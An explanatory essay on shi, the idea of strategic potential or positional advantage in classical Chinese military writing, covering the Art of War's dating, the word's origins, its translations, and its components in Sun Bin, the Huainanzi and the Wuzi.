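# Shi: strategic potential and positional advantage in classical Chinese military thought

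## The book, the word and its translations

Shi (勢) is a term in classical Chinese military and political thought. It means the potential for effect created by how forces, ground, morale and timing relate to one another at a given moment. A boulder at the top of a slope has far more shi than the same boulder on level ground. The best-known source is the *Art of War* (*Sunzi bingfa*, "Master Sun's military methods"), a short treatise in thirteen chapters, the fifth of which is titled "Shi". Political writers later applied the term to rulers.

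### The *Art of War* and its date

The treatise belongs to the Warring States period (475–221 BC), when several large kingdoms fought for control of the Chinese world until Qin conquered the others. Infantry armies grew very large, and scholars travelled from court to court advising rulers on how to use them.

Tradition gives the book a single author and an earlier date. The Han historian Sima Qian, writing about 90 BC, says that Sun Wu brought thirteen chapters on war to King Helu of Wu (reigned 514–496 BC). The king asked him to demonstrate his methods by drilling 180 palace women. When they laughed at the commands, Sun Wu had the two company leaders, both favourites of the king, beheaded, and the rest then drilled in silence. Sun Wu became a general and helped Wu to take the capital of its rival, Chu, in 506 BC. Lionel Giles, whose English translation of Sunzi's *The Art of War* appeared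 in 1910, regarded Sima Qian as by far the most important authority on Sun Wu.

Later scholars have trusted the story less. Brooks (2010), in *Sun Wu*, states that no such person ever lived, traces the first doubts to the Song dynasty scholar Ye Shi (1150–1223), and argues that Sima Qian's tale of the palace women borrows from a version that already circulated with the treatise. According to *Sunzi*, a chapter in a Princeton volume, the treatise's vocabulary does not fit 500 BC, because it assumes readers already familiar with philosophical notions such as Heaven and the Way.

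In April 1972, construction workers at Yinqueshan, a hill near Linyi in Shandong province, broke into ancient tombs. One held 4,942 strips of bamboo, the ordinary writing material of the time. *Writings on Warfare Found in Ancient Chinese Tombs* (Lewis 2005) dates the burial to the 130s BC. The strips included a version of the *Art of War* close to the one that later editors handed down, though many readings differ and the chapters were apparently in a different order. They also included some previously unknown chapters and a lost treatise under the name of Sun Bin, a strategist of the fourth century BC whom tradition makes a descendant of Sun Wu.

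The bamboo strips prove that the treatise existed by the early Han and that Sun Bin's was a separate work, but not that Sun Wu existed, because they were copied more than three and a half centuries after the campaign against Chu. China Daily's *Bamboo slips from Han Dynasty on display at Shandong Museum* (2025) presents the discovery as shedding light on Sun Wu's life and ending doubts, but it ended only some of them.

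The strips allow a better guess at when the text was written, mainly because one of the new chapters contains a prophecy. In it, the king of Wu asks which of the six clans then dividing the state of Jin will perish first. Master Sun correctly names three clans in order, the last of which fell in 453 BC, so the passage must be later than that. He then predicts that the Zhao clan will win control of all of Jin, which never happened. Some scholars concluded that the author wrote before 403 BC, when Jin was formally split between Zhao and two others. The historian Li Ling replied that nobody in the late fifth century would have expected Zhao to prevail over its stronger neighbour Wei, whereas in the early third century Zhao was fighting Qin for supremacy and sometimes beating it. Lewis finds this persuasive but not decisive, and adds that the Yinqueshan version of the chapter on spies alludes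 to an intrigue that succeeded in 284 BC. If the new chapters are later elaborations, as Li Ling holds, the older core dates from the middle of the fourth century or somewhat before.

Victor Mair, whose 2007 translation is excerpted in Pinyin.info's *The Art of War* (2008), similarly concludes that the book took shape over about seventy-five years, from the mid-fourth century to the first quarter of the third century BC. The Warring States Project, a research group on early Chinese texts, dates each chapter separately, placing the one on shi at about 318 BC, the opening chapter at about 300 and the one on spies at about 270. Dates this precise are much less secure than the broader finding that the book is a composite work that was in circulation by about the middle of the Warring States period.

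A book written by several people over several decades may not use shi in one sense throughout. Lewis describes most of the *Art of War* as bundles of maxims with little logical connection, so readers should not expect a definition from which the rest follows. He also thinks that scholars seeking office probably wrote the military treatises, borrowing a famous general's name and addressing rulers who wanted large gains at small risk. If he is right, the doctrine of shi is a theory of victory composed largely at court, and it leaves out the accidents of battle. The Princeton chapter, however, allows that the author or authors may have seen real combat.

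### From setting nets to holding an advantage

The word is far older than the treatise. The modern character 勢 has the sign for force (li 力) at the bottom, but early scribes wrote the word without that sign, as 埶, which was also the character for planting and cultivating. The palaeographer Qiu Xigui traced 埶 to the oracle bones, the bones and turtle shells on which Shang dynasty diviners carved their questions and results in the late second millennium BC. Qiu found that it meant "to set up" or "to plant" in these inscriptions. The earliest forms show a hand, a tree and the sign for earth.

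One of the inscriptions is about planting trees. Others are about hunting, and record a catch after someone sets a net in the east and another after the king sets a net. In one case the scribe wrote the whole act as a single character made up of a hand, a tree, earth, a net and an eye, which is perhaps the animal's. An early military use appears on a bronze vessel of the Western Zhou (about 1046–771 BC), which records a royal order to take charge of the camps of the Six Armies and the Eight Armies. The word for the camps is shi, in the sense of things that someone has set up. The word does not mean momentum or advantage in any inscription of this age.

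By the Warring States it meant a good deal more. Boqun Zhou, a historian of early Chinese thought at the University of Hong Kong, sorts its meanings into four groups:

- **Set-up:** circumstance, configuration, deployment. This is the original sense.
- **External device or institution:** what people add from outside, as against inborn nature or talent. Bamboo manuscripts from a tomb at Guodian use shi in this way for the social norms that draw out human nature.
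- **Leverage:** strategic or positional advantage, power, influence.
- **Momentum:** potential, force.

The first and third senses can be very close. The *Huainanzi*, a philosophical compendium of the second century BC, gives the example of a mat six feet long. Even a clumsy person can get over it when it lies flat, but a gifted one finds it hard to clear when it stands on end. Only the set-up differs between the two cases, and that changes who has the advantage.

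Momentum is harder to explain, and Zhou has offered two accounts of how the word came to mean it. The earlier one, from 2019, begins with the crossbow, which came into use in China around the fifth century BC, at about the time professional military thinkers appeared. Zhou suggests that these thinkers took a word for things set up and applied it mainly to mechanical set-ups. On this account, the word then gained two senses from what a lever can do with a weight. Holding it up, as a crane does, gave "leverage", and hurling it, as a crossbow or a trebuchet does, gave "momentum". The original sense survived alongside these until the Han, when a related word, she (設), took it over. Zhou calls this scenario hypothetical, because too little text survives to support the step through the crossbow. The most conspicuous evidence is a chapter from Yinqueshan that has shi in its title and describes the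 crossbow, but it belongs to the Sun Bin treatise, whose compilers were still at work in the early third century BC, long after the word's meaning would have changed.

*Hunting and Warfare* (Zhou 2023) traces the military use of shi to hunting rather than engineering. Early sources often use the word for setting animal traps, and on this account military thinkers borrowed it because they saw their own skill in the trapper's ability to read the ground, arrange the device and let the quarry come. One strength of the account is that it starts from a use attested in the oracle bones. But many centuries separate the Shang inscriptions from the military treatises, and the likeness between trapping and generalship, though suggestive, does not document a borrowing. The hunting and engineering accounts are compatible, since a trap and a loaded crossbow are both devices arranged beforehand and set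 off by a slight movement.

Lu (1999), in *The Notion of Shih (勢) in the Military school of Ancient China*, instead traces the word to the plough. Both proposals have a farming background, but the hand, tree and earth in the oldest graphs favour Qiu's derivation from planting. Lu also concludes that shi in the military writers involves relations of time and place and is never a fixed quantity. That conclusion does not depend on the plough and is compatible with the mat.

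### Five translators

English has no word that covers all four groups, so each translator must favour some of them. Giles's Sunzi titles the fifth chapter "Energy", and the Chinese Text Project's *兵势* still prints that title beside the Chinese. "Energy" conveys momentum, but it also suggests something inside the troops that they could carry anywhere. It therefore leaves out the role of position, which is the slope in Sunzi's image of a boulder rolling down a mountain.

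Samuel Griffith, an American general whose translation appeared in 1963, kept "Energy" for the title but used "potential" in one place in the text and "situation" in another. These choices reflect the range of the Chinese word, but English readers cannot tell that they all translate a single term. Roger Ames, whose 1993 translation was the first in English to use the Yinqueshan strips, chose "strategic advantage". This emphasises leverage and makes shi comparative, since an advantage is always over somebody. It suits the first chapter, in which, according to the Encyclopedia.com article *The Art of War*, the ruler should fashion shi out of a prior assessment of both sides. But it loses the sense of something stored and ready for release.

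Ralph Sawyer, the translator of *The Seven Military Classics Of Ancient China*, translates *shi* as "strategic configuration of power". The phrase is clumsy, but it is the only one of the five renderings to name both the arrangement and the force. The Strategy Bridge's *Interpreting Sun Tzu* judges Sawyer's work more consistent and literal than that of Giles or Griffith. Mair's glossary, excerpted on Pinyin.info, lists "configuration" first, followed by meanings that include circumstances, efficacy, inertia, authority and positional advantage, and describes the term as among the most ineffable in the book. "Configuration" is closest to the oracle bones, but taken alone it is also the most static, since it could equally describe a heap of stones.

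The English word chosen for shi affects whether the reader takes it to be a quantity of force, a lead over an opponent, or an arrangement. The English translation of the French philosopher François Jullien adds "propensity", a direction in which things already tend. *New Perspectives on the Sunzi (Sun Tzu) from Contemporary Chinese Military Writings*, an essay surveying work on the treatise, holds that no translation is best and that those of Ames, Mair and Sawyer complement one another. Others leave the word in Chinese. Bowdoin College's teaching site, for example, uses the older spelling shih and explains it as an ever-changing configuration of power in one's surroundings.

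### The neighbouring terms

Chinese discussions of shi repeatedly use a few other terms. Xing (形), "form" or "disposition", is an army's measurable strength and visible arrangement. Orthodox force (zheng 正) engages the enemy in the expected way, and unorthodox force (qi 奇) wins by being different or unexpected. These labels describe how a force is used, so the same troops can serve as either. Quan (權) originally meant the lever or weight of a balance, and Stanford's *Sūnzĭ 孫子 Bīng Fă 兵法 Art of War* glosses it with meanings that range from weighing and assessing to expedients and stratagems.

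The primary meaning of ji 機 (trigger) is the trigger of a crossbow. Zhou (2021), in *Subtle and Dangerous*, traces how the word came to mean any slight beginning with grave and far-reaching results. Qi 氣 (morale), the spirit or vital energy of troops, is romanized the same way as the word for unorthodox force, although the Chinese characters and tones differ. Using the English word "morale" avoids confusing the two.

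### Power and options

All these terms describe ways in which one side achieves more than its numbers would suggest, so it is natural to call shi a kind of power. A common view measures an agent's power by how many actions or outcomes are open to it. Much in the history of the word fits this view. An army on good ground, with its supplies safe and its reserves uncommitted, can do many things that a badly placed army cannot.

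Other examples don't fit well with the idea that shi means having many options. A net in the right place does one thing, the upright mat gives its owner no new choices and only makes a task harder for someone else, and the boulder above the valley can go only one way. If the strength in these cases comes from having options, it is not obvious whose options they are or how to count them. Shi is either a distinct kind of power that lies in arrangement and direction, or an old and vivid name for having many options. The military writers' account of how an army acquires shi is the place to start deciding which.

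## How shi is built up, stored and released

### Counting and weighing

In the *Art of War*, an army's shi comes on top of a count of the strength on both sides. In chapter 1 Master Sun, the speaker throughout, names five matters for a ruler to examine before going to war: the Way, meaning agreement between the people and their ruler; heaven, meaning weather and season; earth, meaning distances and the difficulty of the ground; the character of the commander; and the army's organisation and supply. Seven comparisons follow, which the Chinese Text Project's *Laying Plans* sets out in Chinese beside Giles's English. They cover which ruler has the Way, which general is more able, which side heaven and earth favour, whose troops carry out orders, whose army is stronger, whose officers and men are better trained, and whose rewards and punishments are clearer. The counting takes place in the ancestral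 temple, and the side with more counts in its favour wins. Master Sun claims that he can tell the victor from this alone.

Zhou (2019), in *Mechanical Metaphors in Early Chinese Thought*, thinks that counting rods could give a rough figure for weather and ground but none for a commander's virtues, such as benevolence, and finds a more realistic procedure in chapter 4. Its steps run from land to measurement, quantity, numbers, weighing and finally victory, as in the Chinese Text Project's *Tactical Dispositions*. The chapter doesn't explain these terms, but the traditional commentators, whom Zhou follows, connect them through food. Officials measure the arable land, the land yields a certain quantity of grain, the grain feeds a certain number of soldiers, and the general weighs that number against the enemy's. On this reasoning, a state with twice the farmland could keep roughly twice the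 army. For the last step, the chapter compares a victorious army to a yi weighed against a zhu, and a defeated one to a zhu against a yi. A yi was several hundred times heavier than a zhu, so a ruler with that advantage could be almost sure of the result before fighting.

Distance from home weakens an invading army. In one of the Sun Bin chapters from Yinqueshan, the invader is the "guest" and the defender the "host", and a guest with double the force is only a match for a host with half. Zhou warns against taking the implied ratio of four to one literally, because "double" and "half" were stock ways of describing efficiency, but the reasoning is sound, since an invader has to carry or buy his food. In chapter 2 of the *Art of War*, Master Sun recommends living off the enemy's stores, and values one measure of the enemy's grain at twenty of his own. The Sun Bin chapter goes further and rejects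 the idea of deciding wars by arithmetic. If numbers or wealth gave victory, it argues, one could fight by adding up counting rods or measuring millet. A commander who can split the enemy and check his advance has more than enough with a pennyweight of troops, while one who cannot has too few even with several times the enemy's numbers.

Shi first appears in chapter 1, just after the seven comparisons. Once the ruler has accepted a favourable calculation, the general makes shi to assist it from outside. Master Sun adds that shi means controlling quan in accordance with advantage. Giles's translation hides the technical term by having the general avail himself of "helpful circumstances". The verb "makes" matters because a general can create shi on the eve of a campaign, unlike a harvest, and add it to the strength that already exists.

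Zhou translates quan in this sentence as "leverage", a reading that depends on the fact that the same beam can weigh goods or lift a load. A merchant weighs goods by hanging the beam from its middle and watching which end sinks. A labourer lifts a load by putting the pivot close to it and pushing on the long arm, so that one kilogram three metres from the pivot holds up three kilograms at one metre. The Mohist Canon, a technical work by followers of the craftsman-philosopher Mozi, describes both operations, though without the ratios. On this reading, calculation weighs the two armies as they stand, and shi shifts the pivot, which fits the order of the chapter well. But quan could also mean adapting to circumstances, and "adapting as advantage dictates", which doesn't involve a lever, is an equally possible translation.

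The next lines describe how the general makes shi, mostly through deception. He looks incapable when he is capable and far off when he is near; he holds out bait, provokes the hot-tempered, tires the rested and divides the united. Master Sun closes the list with a phrase that can mean either that one must not reveal these devices in advance or that one cannot teach them in advance. On both readings they stay out of the temple count, since they depend on what the enemy does next. If the Warring States Project's dates are right, the opening chapter was written nearly two decades after the chapter on shi, so the order of count first and shi second may be an afterthought.

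### The smaller army as the larger one

Chapter 6 has the plainest case of an arrangement that alters the balance without adding men. The general hides his own dispositions and exposes the enemy's. The enemy cannot tell where the attack will come, so he has to guard every place it might. Strengthening the front leaves him few men at the rear, strengthening the left leaves few on the right, and if he sends men everywhere he is weak everywhere. Giles's version, in the Chinese Text Project's *Weak Points and Strong*, describes the result as "a whole pitted against separate parts of a whole". In the Chinese text's figures, we are one and the enemy splits into ten, so we attack one of his parts with ten times its strength.

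The ratio of ten to one holds only if the two armies are the same size overall. A smaller army has a lower local ratio, but it can still outnumber the enemy where it attacks. If 10,000 men stay together while 30,000 spread evenly over ten places, the 10,000 meet 3,000 wherever they strike. They have a local advantage of 10 to 3, although they are outnumbered 3 to 1 overall. In general, A men who stay together against B men spread evenly over n places have a local ratio of nA to B, so they outnumber the enemy they meet whenever n is greater than B divided by A.

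| Places the 30,000 guard | Men at each place | Local ratio for the 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 5 to 3 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 10 to 3 |

Master Sun therefore defines the few as those who must prepare against others, and the many as those who make others prepare against them. Zhou distinguishes an army's total size from its size at one spot, and stresses that a local advantage is brief because the enemy will hurry to correct the imbalance. In the example, if three more detachments arrived, the defenders would number 12,000, ignoring casualties, and the attackers would no longer outnumber them. Master Sun gives two reasons why these reinforcements may not arrive in time. The first is that an army that knows neither the place nor the day of battle cannot bring its left wing to help its right even across a few li (a li was roughly 400 metres),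 let alone several dozen. The second is that forced marches leave men behind, and in chapter 7 he estimates that only half the army arrives after a forced march of fifty li. If each relieving detachment lost half its men on the road, the defenders would need five detachments instead of three to regain the larger number.

The same figures apply to the attackers, who must also march, but they have the advantage of knowing where they are going. Chapter 6 opens with the remark that whoever reaches the field first waits at ease, while the latecomer arrives tired. Master Sun also expects the general to choose what the enemy worries about. If the general wants a battle, he attacks a place the enemy has to relieve, and the enemy will come out even from behind high walls. If he does not want a battle, he can camp behind a line scratched on the ground, provided he has drawn the enemy off in another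 direction.

A stronger army can use this method too. If it hid its intentions, it could make the smaller army guard ten places with 1,000 men at each, and would then outnumber each detachment thirty to one. The argument is that concealment and initiative can outweigh a threefold difference in numbers, provided the opponent feels obliged to defend everything. An enemy who leaves nine places empty and keeps his 30,000 men together restores the original ratio, but gives up the places he has abandoned.

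Chapters 4 and 6 seem to disagree about how far a general controls victory. In chapter 4, Master Sun says that one can know victory but cannot make it, because a general can put himself beyond defeat but only the enemy can provide the opening. In chapter 6, discussing the large army of Yue, he says that victory can be made, since a general can keep even a larger enemy from fighting. Different people may have written the two lines, but they are fairly easy to reconcile. No general can guarantee that the enemy will divide its forces, though he can do a good deal to make dividing look necessary. Shi would then improve the chances of victory without making it certain.

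An army can be superior at one spot without having more men there. Zhou distinguishes the numerical advantage of chapter 6 from qualitative advantages, which are covered most fully in another Sun Bin chapter, on orthodox and unorthodox force. In that chapter, rest is unorthodox against fatigue, a full stomach against hunger, and order against disorder, and the expert meets each thing with whatever overcomes it, as one puts out a fire with water. When armies of about equal size meet, such differences decide the result. The distinction is useful, although the Sun Bin list blurs it by ending with many against few, which is a numerical advantage.

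### Torrent, raptor and crossbow

Chapter 5, which is about shi itself, begins by comparing the effect of good arrangement to a grindstone thrown at an egg. Master Sun explains the word through images, without defining it, and pairs it with a second term, jie 節. The Chinese Text Project's *Energy* has the images in both Chinese and English. Jie literally means a segment of bamboo and, by extension, a stretch of time. Giles translates it as "decision", but Zhou's "timing" is clearer.

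Rushing water carries stones along with it, and that is shi. Water is soft, and at an ordinary pace it flows round a stone, so the effect comes from its speed. The push of a current on a stone grows with the square of the water's speed and with the area the stone presents, whereas the stone's weight grows with its volume. In the ideal case, the weight of the heaviest stone a stream can move therefore rises with the sixth power of the speed, so water running twice as fast can move stones sixty-four times as heavy. Master Sun had no such formula, but anyone who had watched a river in flood would have seen that a somewhat faster current can move much heavier stones.

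Master Sun illustrates jie, or timing, with a bird of prey that strikes and breaks the body of its victim. A falcon is light, so it does its damage by bringing all its speed to one point at one instant. If it swoops a moment too early or too late, it misses. Master Sun concludes that the good fighter's shi is steep, or perilous (the Chinese word covers both), and his timing is short.

In the crossbow image, shi is like the drawn bow, and timing is like the release of the trigger. Drawing the bow takes strength and time, but the catch then holds the string without further effort. A crossbowman can therefore lie in wait, while an archer with an ordinary bow must hold the full pull with his own arm as he aims. Zhou reads the drawn bow as a spatial image, in which force lies in the arrangement of the parts, and the trigger as a temporal one.

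Writers also used the trigger as a metaphor in other contexts, and the examples in Zhou's 2021 article on it range from an unguarded remark to an outnumbered army. Some stressed how small the trigger was. The political thinker Shen Buhai said that an enlightened ruler settles the world with a trigger of "three inches", which is almost exactly the length of the blade that the shooter pulls on one bronze trigger from a middle Warring States tomb (6.7 centimetres). Others put more stress on the finality of release, warning that a team of four horses cannot catch a word once the tongue has let it go.

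A story in the *Lüshi chunqiu*, a compendium of the third century BC, compares a whole battle to a crossbow trigger. On the eve of fighting the army of Zheng, the Song commander Hua Yuan killed a lamb to feast his warriors but gave none to his charioteer. The next day the charioteer drove him into the middle of the Zheng army, and Song lost both the battle and its commander. The narrator comments that a crossbow will not shoot if its trigger is off by a grain of millet, and that a battle is a giant trigger. Zhou reasonably finds the tale contrived, but it adds a point missing from chapter 5, that a device which turns small causes into large effects also magnifies small faults.

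In chapter 5 the trigger stands for the right instant, and the text does not mention how small the movement is. Zhou thinks the word ji may have acquired its later sense of "opportune moment" from this line.

Sun Bin's chapter on shi, from the Yinqueshan texts, uses the crossbow in yet another way. It counts bows and crossbows as shi because the archer shoots from between shoulder and chest and kills a man a hundred paces away, who does not know what path the arrow took. The passage seems to be about reach and concealment, since the archer is far from danger and the victim learns of the shot when it hits him. That is closer to chapter 6, in which the enemy cannot tell where the attack will come from, than to the stored force of chapter 5. Zhou reads the passage as the clearest early description of what a trigger does, but it does not distinguish bows from crossbows, and an ordinary bow has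 no trigger.

### The stone on the mountain

Chapter 5 ends by comparing soldiers to logs and stones, which lie still on level ground and move on a slope, and which stop if they are square and roll if they are round. When a general sends his men skilfully into battle, their shi is like that of a round stone rolling down a mountain a thousand ren high (literally about a mile). Chapter 4 ends with nearly the same image, in which a victorious commander sends his people into battle like pent-up water bursting into a gorge a thousand ren deep, but Master Sun calls this xing, not shi.

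It is puzzling that the two images have different names, xing and shi, since each has a mass, a height and a release. The best clue is the context in each chapter. The water in chapter 4 follows a comparison of two weights, the yi and the zhu, and is mainly a large quantity that somebody has saved up. The single stone in chapter 5 has no stated size and owes its force to the slope and its own roundness, so a general might find or arrange something similar without a large harvest behind him. A few lines before the stone, Master Sun attributes strength and weakness to xing. Still, the difference is one of emphasis. Water behind a dam has shi in the ordinary sense of the word, and the Han dynasty bibliographers combined the two terms to name a single class of military books, xingshi. As Zhou notes, the historian Li Ling borrows that label for chapters 4 to 6 as a group.

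The modern concept of gravitational potential energy fits the stone closely. A stone of mass m at height h has potential energy mgh, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. A one-tonne stone on a ledge 100 metres above a valley has 1,000 × 9.8 × 100, or 980,000 joules. On the valley floor it has none to release. The stone's weight, shape and hardness are the same in both places, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by examining the stone.

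Raising the stone to the ledge stores about 980,000 joules. A labourer working steadily at 75 watts would take more than three and a half hours to supply that much energy, even if he wasted none of it. On a steep slope, the falling stone releases it all within seconds. A shove of 20 joules, if that is enough to tip the stone off the ledge, releases 49,000 times as much energy. The person who pushes contributes almost nothing to the force of the blow. He chooses when the stone falls, and the slope determines its direction. Once the stone comes to rest at the bottom, the stored energy is gone, and restoring it would take another three and a half hours of hauling.

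An army builds up shi slowly, by scouting, marching to good ground, resting, eating and keeping out of sight before a fight that may last an hour. Master Sun compares shi to a drawn crossbow, which somebody must have made the effort to draw. He also compares it to a stone rolling down a mountain, but he never mentions anyone carrying the stone up, and a general may simply have found it there.

The formula also leaves out the roundness he insists on. A square block of the same mass at the same height has the same mgh, but it stays where it is because its shape means a harder push is needed to release that energy. Zhou takes the shape to stand for the troops' internal condition and the slope for their external conditions, and says the commander has to work on both.

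The drawn crossbow is a difficult case for the view that power is the number of things an agent can do. A man with an undrawn crossbow can draw it and hit any of the same targets within a minute. Drawing it in advance therefore gives him more options if one counts what he can do in the next second, but not if one counts what he can do in the next minute. The stone is a clearer case, because pushing it leaves its owner with fewer options. He can no longer choose between pushing and waiting.

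### Why an army is not a stone

Shi resembles energy in the order of events, but the comparison fails for quantities. In chapter 6 Master Sun says that water has no constant form and an army no constant shi, and that the general wins by adapting to the enemy in front of him. If the men in the valley see the stone in time and step aside, it hits nobody, even though it still has its 980,000 joules. Unlike the stone's energy, much of an army's shi thus depends on what the other side knows. Physicists may also measure height from any level they choose, but an army's height matters relative to the enemy, who can change it by marching uphill.

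War also has no equivalent of the conservation of energy. Lifting a given stone 100 metres always stores the same amount of energy, and its fall always releases that amount. An army that climbs all night to a ridge may find in the morning that the enemy has gone round it, so that the climb has only tired the men. An army can also gain an advantage without working for it, as Zheng did because of how Hua Yuan fed his men.

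A victory may even add to an army's stored shi. In chapter 2 Master Sun advises the victor to mix captured chariots in with his own and treat prisoners well, which he describes as beating the enemy and growing stronger. But a victory also shows the enemy how the general arranged his forces. This is presumably why Master Sun says in chapter 6 that a general should not repeat the arrangement that has just won him a battle, and that the best arrangement is one no spy can make out.

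Shi has no unit of measurement. An engineer can add the energy of a raised weight to that of a bent spring because both are measured in joules. Later military writers sorted shi into three kinds but gave them no common measure, so a general with high ground and frightened troops has to judge how far one offsets the other. The local ratio in chapter 6 is the only part of the doctrine that comes close to a number, and even that only works if the soldiers on both sides are equally effective.

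### Seeking victory from shi

Just before the image of the rolling stone, Master Sun says that the good fighter seeks victory from shi and does not demand it of individuals, and can therefore choose his men and rely on shi. The verb for "demand", ze 責, also means "to blame", and both senses fit. A commander who has put his troops in a bad position should not expect exceptional bravery to make up for it, and if they run, he should consider where he put them before blaming them.

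Dividing the enemy is a practical example. When 10,000 men face a detachment of 3,000, ordinary soldiers can probably win without doing anything exceptional. If the same 10,000 faced the enemy's full 30,000 in the open, each man would have to be worth three of the enemy, and a general who counted on that would be demanding victory from individuals.

The quality of soldiers still matters. Chapter 1 includes training and the general's ability among its seven comparisons, and here too the commander chooses his men. Zhou reads the passage as recommending that the general treat personal qualities impersonally, with courage as one more condition to work on, like the ground. That fits the text well, since a few lines earlier Master Sun calls even courage a matter of shi.

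Master Sun shows the same attitude in chapter 4, where he praises the skilled fighters of old. They earned no reputation for wisdom or courage because they won where winning was easy, against an enemy who had already lost. He compares this to lifting a hair, which takes no great strength, and hearing thunder, which takes no sharp ear. A victorious army secures its victory before seeking battle, while a doomed army looks for victory only after it has started fighting. By this standard, a desperate, heroic success is a sign of poor preparation.

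Shi risks being an empty explanation of why armies win if it is identified only by seeing who won. It explains more when an observer could identify it before the fighting, as he could in chapter 6 by counting the men at the chosen place and the hours before help can reach them. The images of chapter 5, such as the boulder on a mountain, offer no such check, so a general could wrongly believe that his army has shi.

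Most of the demand on individuals moves up to the general, who must hide his intentions, guess the enemy's and judge the moment of release. The arrangement will magnify his mistakes along with everything else. Lewis, whom Zhou cites on this point, observes that Warring States writers came to picture the commander as the mind of an army and the troops as its obedient, unthinking body, unlike Hua Yuan's charioteer, who acted on his own ideas.

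## What shi is made of: morale, ground and the enemy's condition

Master Sun uses images such as the torrent and the boulder to show how shi behaves, but he never lists what goes into it. Later writers were more specific. Chapter 15 of the *Huainanzi*, the compendium that also contains the example of the upright mat, has an especially clear list. Liu An, king of Huainan under the Han dynasty, sponsored the book and presented it to the throne in 139 BC. In the foreword to Meyer's *The Dao of the Military* (2012), an English translation of the chapter, John S. Major reports Liu An's claim to have combined the best of all earlier books so well that nobody needed them any longer. Major rightly treats this as an exaggeration, but a chapter written with that aim is a good place to find what earlier military writers counted as shi.

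### Three kinds of shi and two of quan

The shi of morale belongs to an army whose commander is full of courage and makes light of the enemy, and whose soldiers are daring and glad to fight. Their will reaches the clouds, their shouting is like thunder, and the enemy feels their might. (Troops with no way out may fight just as hard, but not gladly.)

The shi of terrain is found at narrow mountain roads, fords and passes, where a thousand men do not dare to pass a single defender. Names for such places include "sheep-gut paths" and "fish-trap gates", the latter because they are easy to enter and hard to leave, like a fish trap.

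The remaining kind, yinshi 因勢, is harder to translate. The verb yin means to go along with something or to build on what is already there, in this case the enemy's bad condition. When enemy troops are tired, slack, disordered, hungry, thirsty, frozen or suffering from the heat, the commander presses them where they are already unsteady.

The chapter then adds two kinds of quan. The quan of knowledge means using spies, planning carefully, laying ambushes, hiding one's own form and appearing where the enemy has no suitable defence. The quan of affairs (事, a different word also romanized as shi) is mostly drill. Picked men stand in the front rank, the units advance and retreat together, and no part of the army gets in another's way, so few of its men are wounded and many of the enemy are.

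Liu An's scholars do not explain why three of these are shi and two are quan. Perhaps the shi are conditions in the army, the ground and the enemy, while the quan are skills that help a commander make more of those conditions. The division isn't neat, since high spirits depend on leadership as much as good drill does. Zhou compares this list with a similar one in another treatise and thinks the military writers used shi, quan and ji (trigger) almost interchangeably.

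The example of the pass shows how much the ingredients of shi depend on one another. If a path has room for only ten men abreast, a thousand attackers must form a hundred ranks, and only the front rank can fight. Ten defenders therefore never face more than ten opponents at a time, but they would still have to beat a hundred ranks in succession and would be exhausted long before the end. So it is more plausible that fear stops the attackers than that they are physically unable to pass. The men at the front expect to die, and the men behind them lose heart. Much of the ground's strength thus comes from its effect on the attackers' morale.

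The defenders' loyalty matters too, because a pass is hard to storm only while somebody is willing to hold it. In chapter 65 of Sima Qian's *Records*, available from the Chinese Text Project as *Biographies of Sunzi and Wu Qi*, Marquis Wu of Wei is sailing down a river and admires the mountains and water that protect his state. His general Wu Qi replies that safety lies in virtue and not in steep places. The word for steep, xian 險, is the one Master Sun uses to describe the good fighter's shi. Wu Qi names three past powers that had lakes, rivers or mountains on either side but fell because they governed badly, and he warns the marquis that if he neglects virtue, the men in his own boat will become his enemies. Sima Qian comments that Wu Qi ranked virtue above xingshi (form and shi together), but then governed the state of Chu so harshly that he lost his life.

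The philosopher Xunzi raised a different objection in the third century BC, in a debate before the king of Zhao. His opponent, the Lord of Linwu, held that advantageous circumstances, stealth and deception matter most in war. Xunzi answered that none of these works against the troops of a benevolent ruler whose people are united behind him. Lorge, in *China to AD 180*, finds this unconvincing as practical advice, since the harsh state of Qin had been winning for four generations. Lorge adds that Xunzi was attacking a caricature, because the treatises of Sunzi and Wuzi both recommend uniting the people. Xunzi may still have been right that a united, rested and well-fed army has few weaknesses to exploit. A commander facing one has to create them himself, with spies and ambushes.

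Knowing the components of shi doesn't make a general able to use them. According to Meyer, the *Huainanzi* holds that deception alone cannot secure victory, and that only a commander with exceptional insight, developed through meditation and physical self-discipline, can read and control the situation. Master Sun's advice not to demand victory of individuals therefore doesn't apply to the commander.

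### The four triggers of the *Wuzi*

The treatise *Wuzi* has a very similar list, which it calls the four ji, or triggers. Tradition attributes the text to Wu Qi, who died around 381 BC, but Lewis shows that much of it must be later. One chapter assumes that Qin has already carried out its great reforms, which suggests a date at least four decades after Wu Qi's death. The same chapter also assumes that there are seven great powers, which was not the case until the 320s.

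| Ingredient | *Huainanzi* | *Wuzi* |
|---|---|---|
| Morale | Shi of morale: a bold commander and eager troops | Trigger of morale: one man decides how a whole army deploys |
| Ground | Shi of terrain: one man deters a thousand | Trigger of terrain: ten men stop a thousand |
| The enemy's condition | Yinshi: push an enemy who is tired, hungry or in disorder | No separate heading |
| Spies and surprise | Quan of knowledge: spies, ambushes, concealment | Trigger of affairs: spies and raids divide the enemy and set his ruler against his ministers |
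| Training and equipment | Quan of affairs: ranks that move together | Trigger of force: sound chariots and boats, practised men and horses |

"Affairs" means drill in one list and spying in the other, so the labels are a poor guide to the contents. The contents agree much better than the labels, but the two lists are not independent. Both use the same phrase for the masses of the three armies and a host of a million men, and both describe the great mountains and famous passes in nearly the same words. Liu An wanted to absorb earlier books, so his scholars probably borrowed from the *Wuzi* or from a source that the *Wuzi* also used.

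The word "trigger" suits the *Wuzi*'s examples, in which something small decides what happens to something large. One man directs an army, ten men block a road, and a spy turns a court against itself. Even the item on equipment mentions the linchpin, the small peg that keeps a chariot wheel on its axle. The link between one man's command and morale is less obvious, but perhaps the idea is that the whole army takes its spirit from him.

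In the *Wuzi*, the commander weakens the enemy by sending light troops back and forth to split its forces and by spreading resentment between its ranks. Its list has no separate place for an enemy who is already weak. But the *Huainanzi* treats finding the enemy tired or hungry as a kind of shi in its own right, so an army can gain shi without any change in its own men or position.

### Advantage as difference

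Sun Bin's chapter on orthodox and unorthodox force, from Yinqueshan, treats strength as relative to what it faces, whereas these lists could suggest that a general adds up an army's morale and good ground. The chapter starts from the five agents (wood, fire, earth, metal and water), each of which overcomes one of the others and gives way to another. Water puts out fire, for example, but earth dams water. The chapter then says that everything else likewise has more than enough of some qualities and too little of others, and that this is its xing and shi.

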